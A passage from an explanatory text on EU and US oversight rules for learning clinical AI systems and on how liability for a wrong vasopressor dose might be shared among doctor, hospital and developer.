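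Article 14 applies equally to fixed and learning policies. A fixed policy is easier to oversee, because staff can learn how it behaves and training materials remain correct. For systems that keep learning, Article 15 also requires measures to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as happened with the weak hearts. As in the United States, the developer can describe planned changes in advance. Under Article 43, changes that were part of the original assessment do not require a new one.

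The law can require a stop button and a person trained to use it, but that person may still not have time to examine 72 recommendations a day.

### Who is responsible for a wrong decision

Suppose a system recommends norepinephrine at 0.40 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the doctor follows the advice, and the patient has a stroke. In another case, the system recommends 0.20, but the doctor keeps the dose at 0.10 and the patient dies of organ failure. Both families may blame the decision, but a court would have to consider what would have happened with a different dose.

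The usual argument for holding the doctor responsible is that the doctor makes the final decision, can examine the patient and may know things that the system does not. A doctor who bears no responsibility may also check the system's advice less carefully. However, a doctor treating a patient cannot tell that the developers mistakenly paired each dose with measurements taken after it. Doctors who fear blame both for following unusual advice and for refusing it may accept the system's advice only when it matches usual care, which would defeat the system's purpose.

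One argument for holding the hospital responsible is that it chooses the system, decides how many patients each doctor has and can see patterns across hundreds of cases. If it ignored a sharp rise in hazardous recommendations, it has a weak case for blaming a doctor who accepted one of them. But hospitals often cannot inspect the training data or the code, and a small hospital may treat too few patients to notice a problem. Making hospitals pay for every error could also discourage them from using systems that help patients overall.

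Only the developer can prevent many errors in the data, the reward and the algorithm, and it can spread the cost of compensation over all its customers. But it does not control how a hospital enters data or how doctors change the system's advice. For example, a doctor who follows only half of a recommendation gives a treatment that the developer never recommended. Developers could also respond to liability by adding warnings that leave every decision to the doctor, without making the system safer.

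The FDA's criteria are relevant to who should be held responsible, although they are not rules about liability. Software exempt from device regulation must enable clinicians to use their own judgement, which strengthens the case for holding them responsible. For urgent decisions, the FDA assumes that clinicians will probably lack the time to review the advice. It would be inconsistent to regulate a sepsis system on that assumption and then blame the doctor for not reviewing its advice thoroughly.

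It is most reasonable to assign responsibility according to who could have prevented the error. A doctor should answer for giving an obviously dangerous dose when there was time to check it, a hospital for poor staffing or ignored warnings, and a developer for faults in the learned policy. Many errors will involve more than one of these failures, and to separate them investigators need a log of the system's version, the data it received, its recommendation, the doctor's response and the dose the patient received.

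The developer bears more responsibility if the policy keeps learning after launch and the developer controls the updates. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require an injured person to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. It also covers defects that arise from updates or continued learning under the manufacturer's control. If a hospital retrains the policy on its own patients' data, it takes on part of the developer's role and should accept part of the developer's responsibility.
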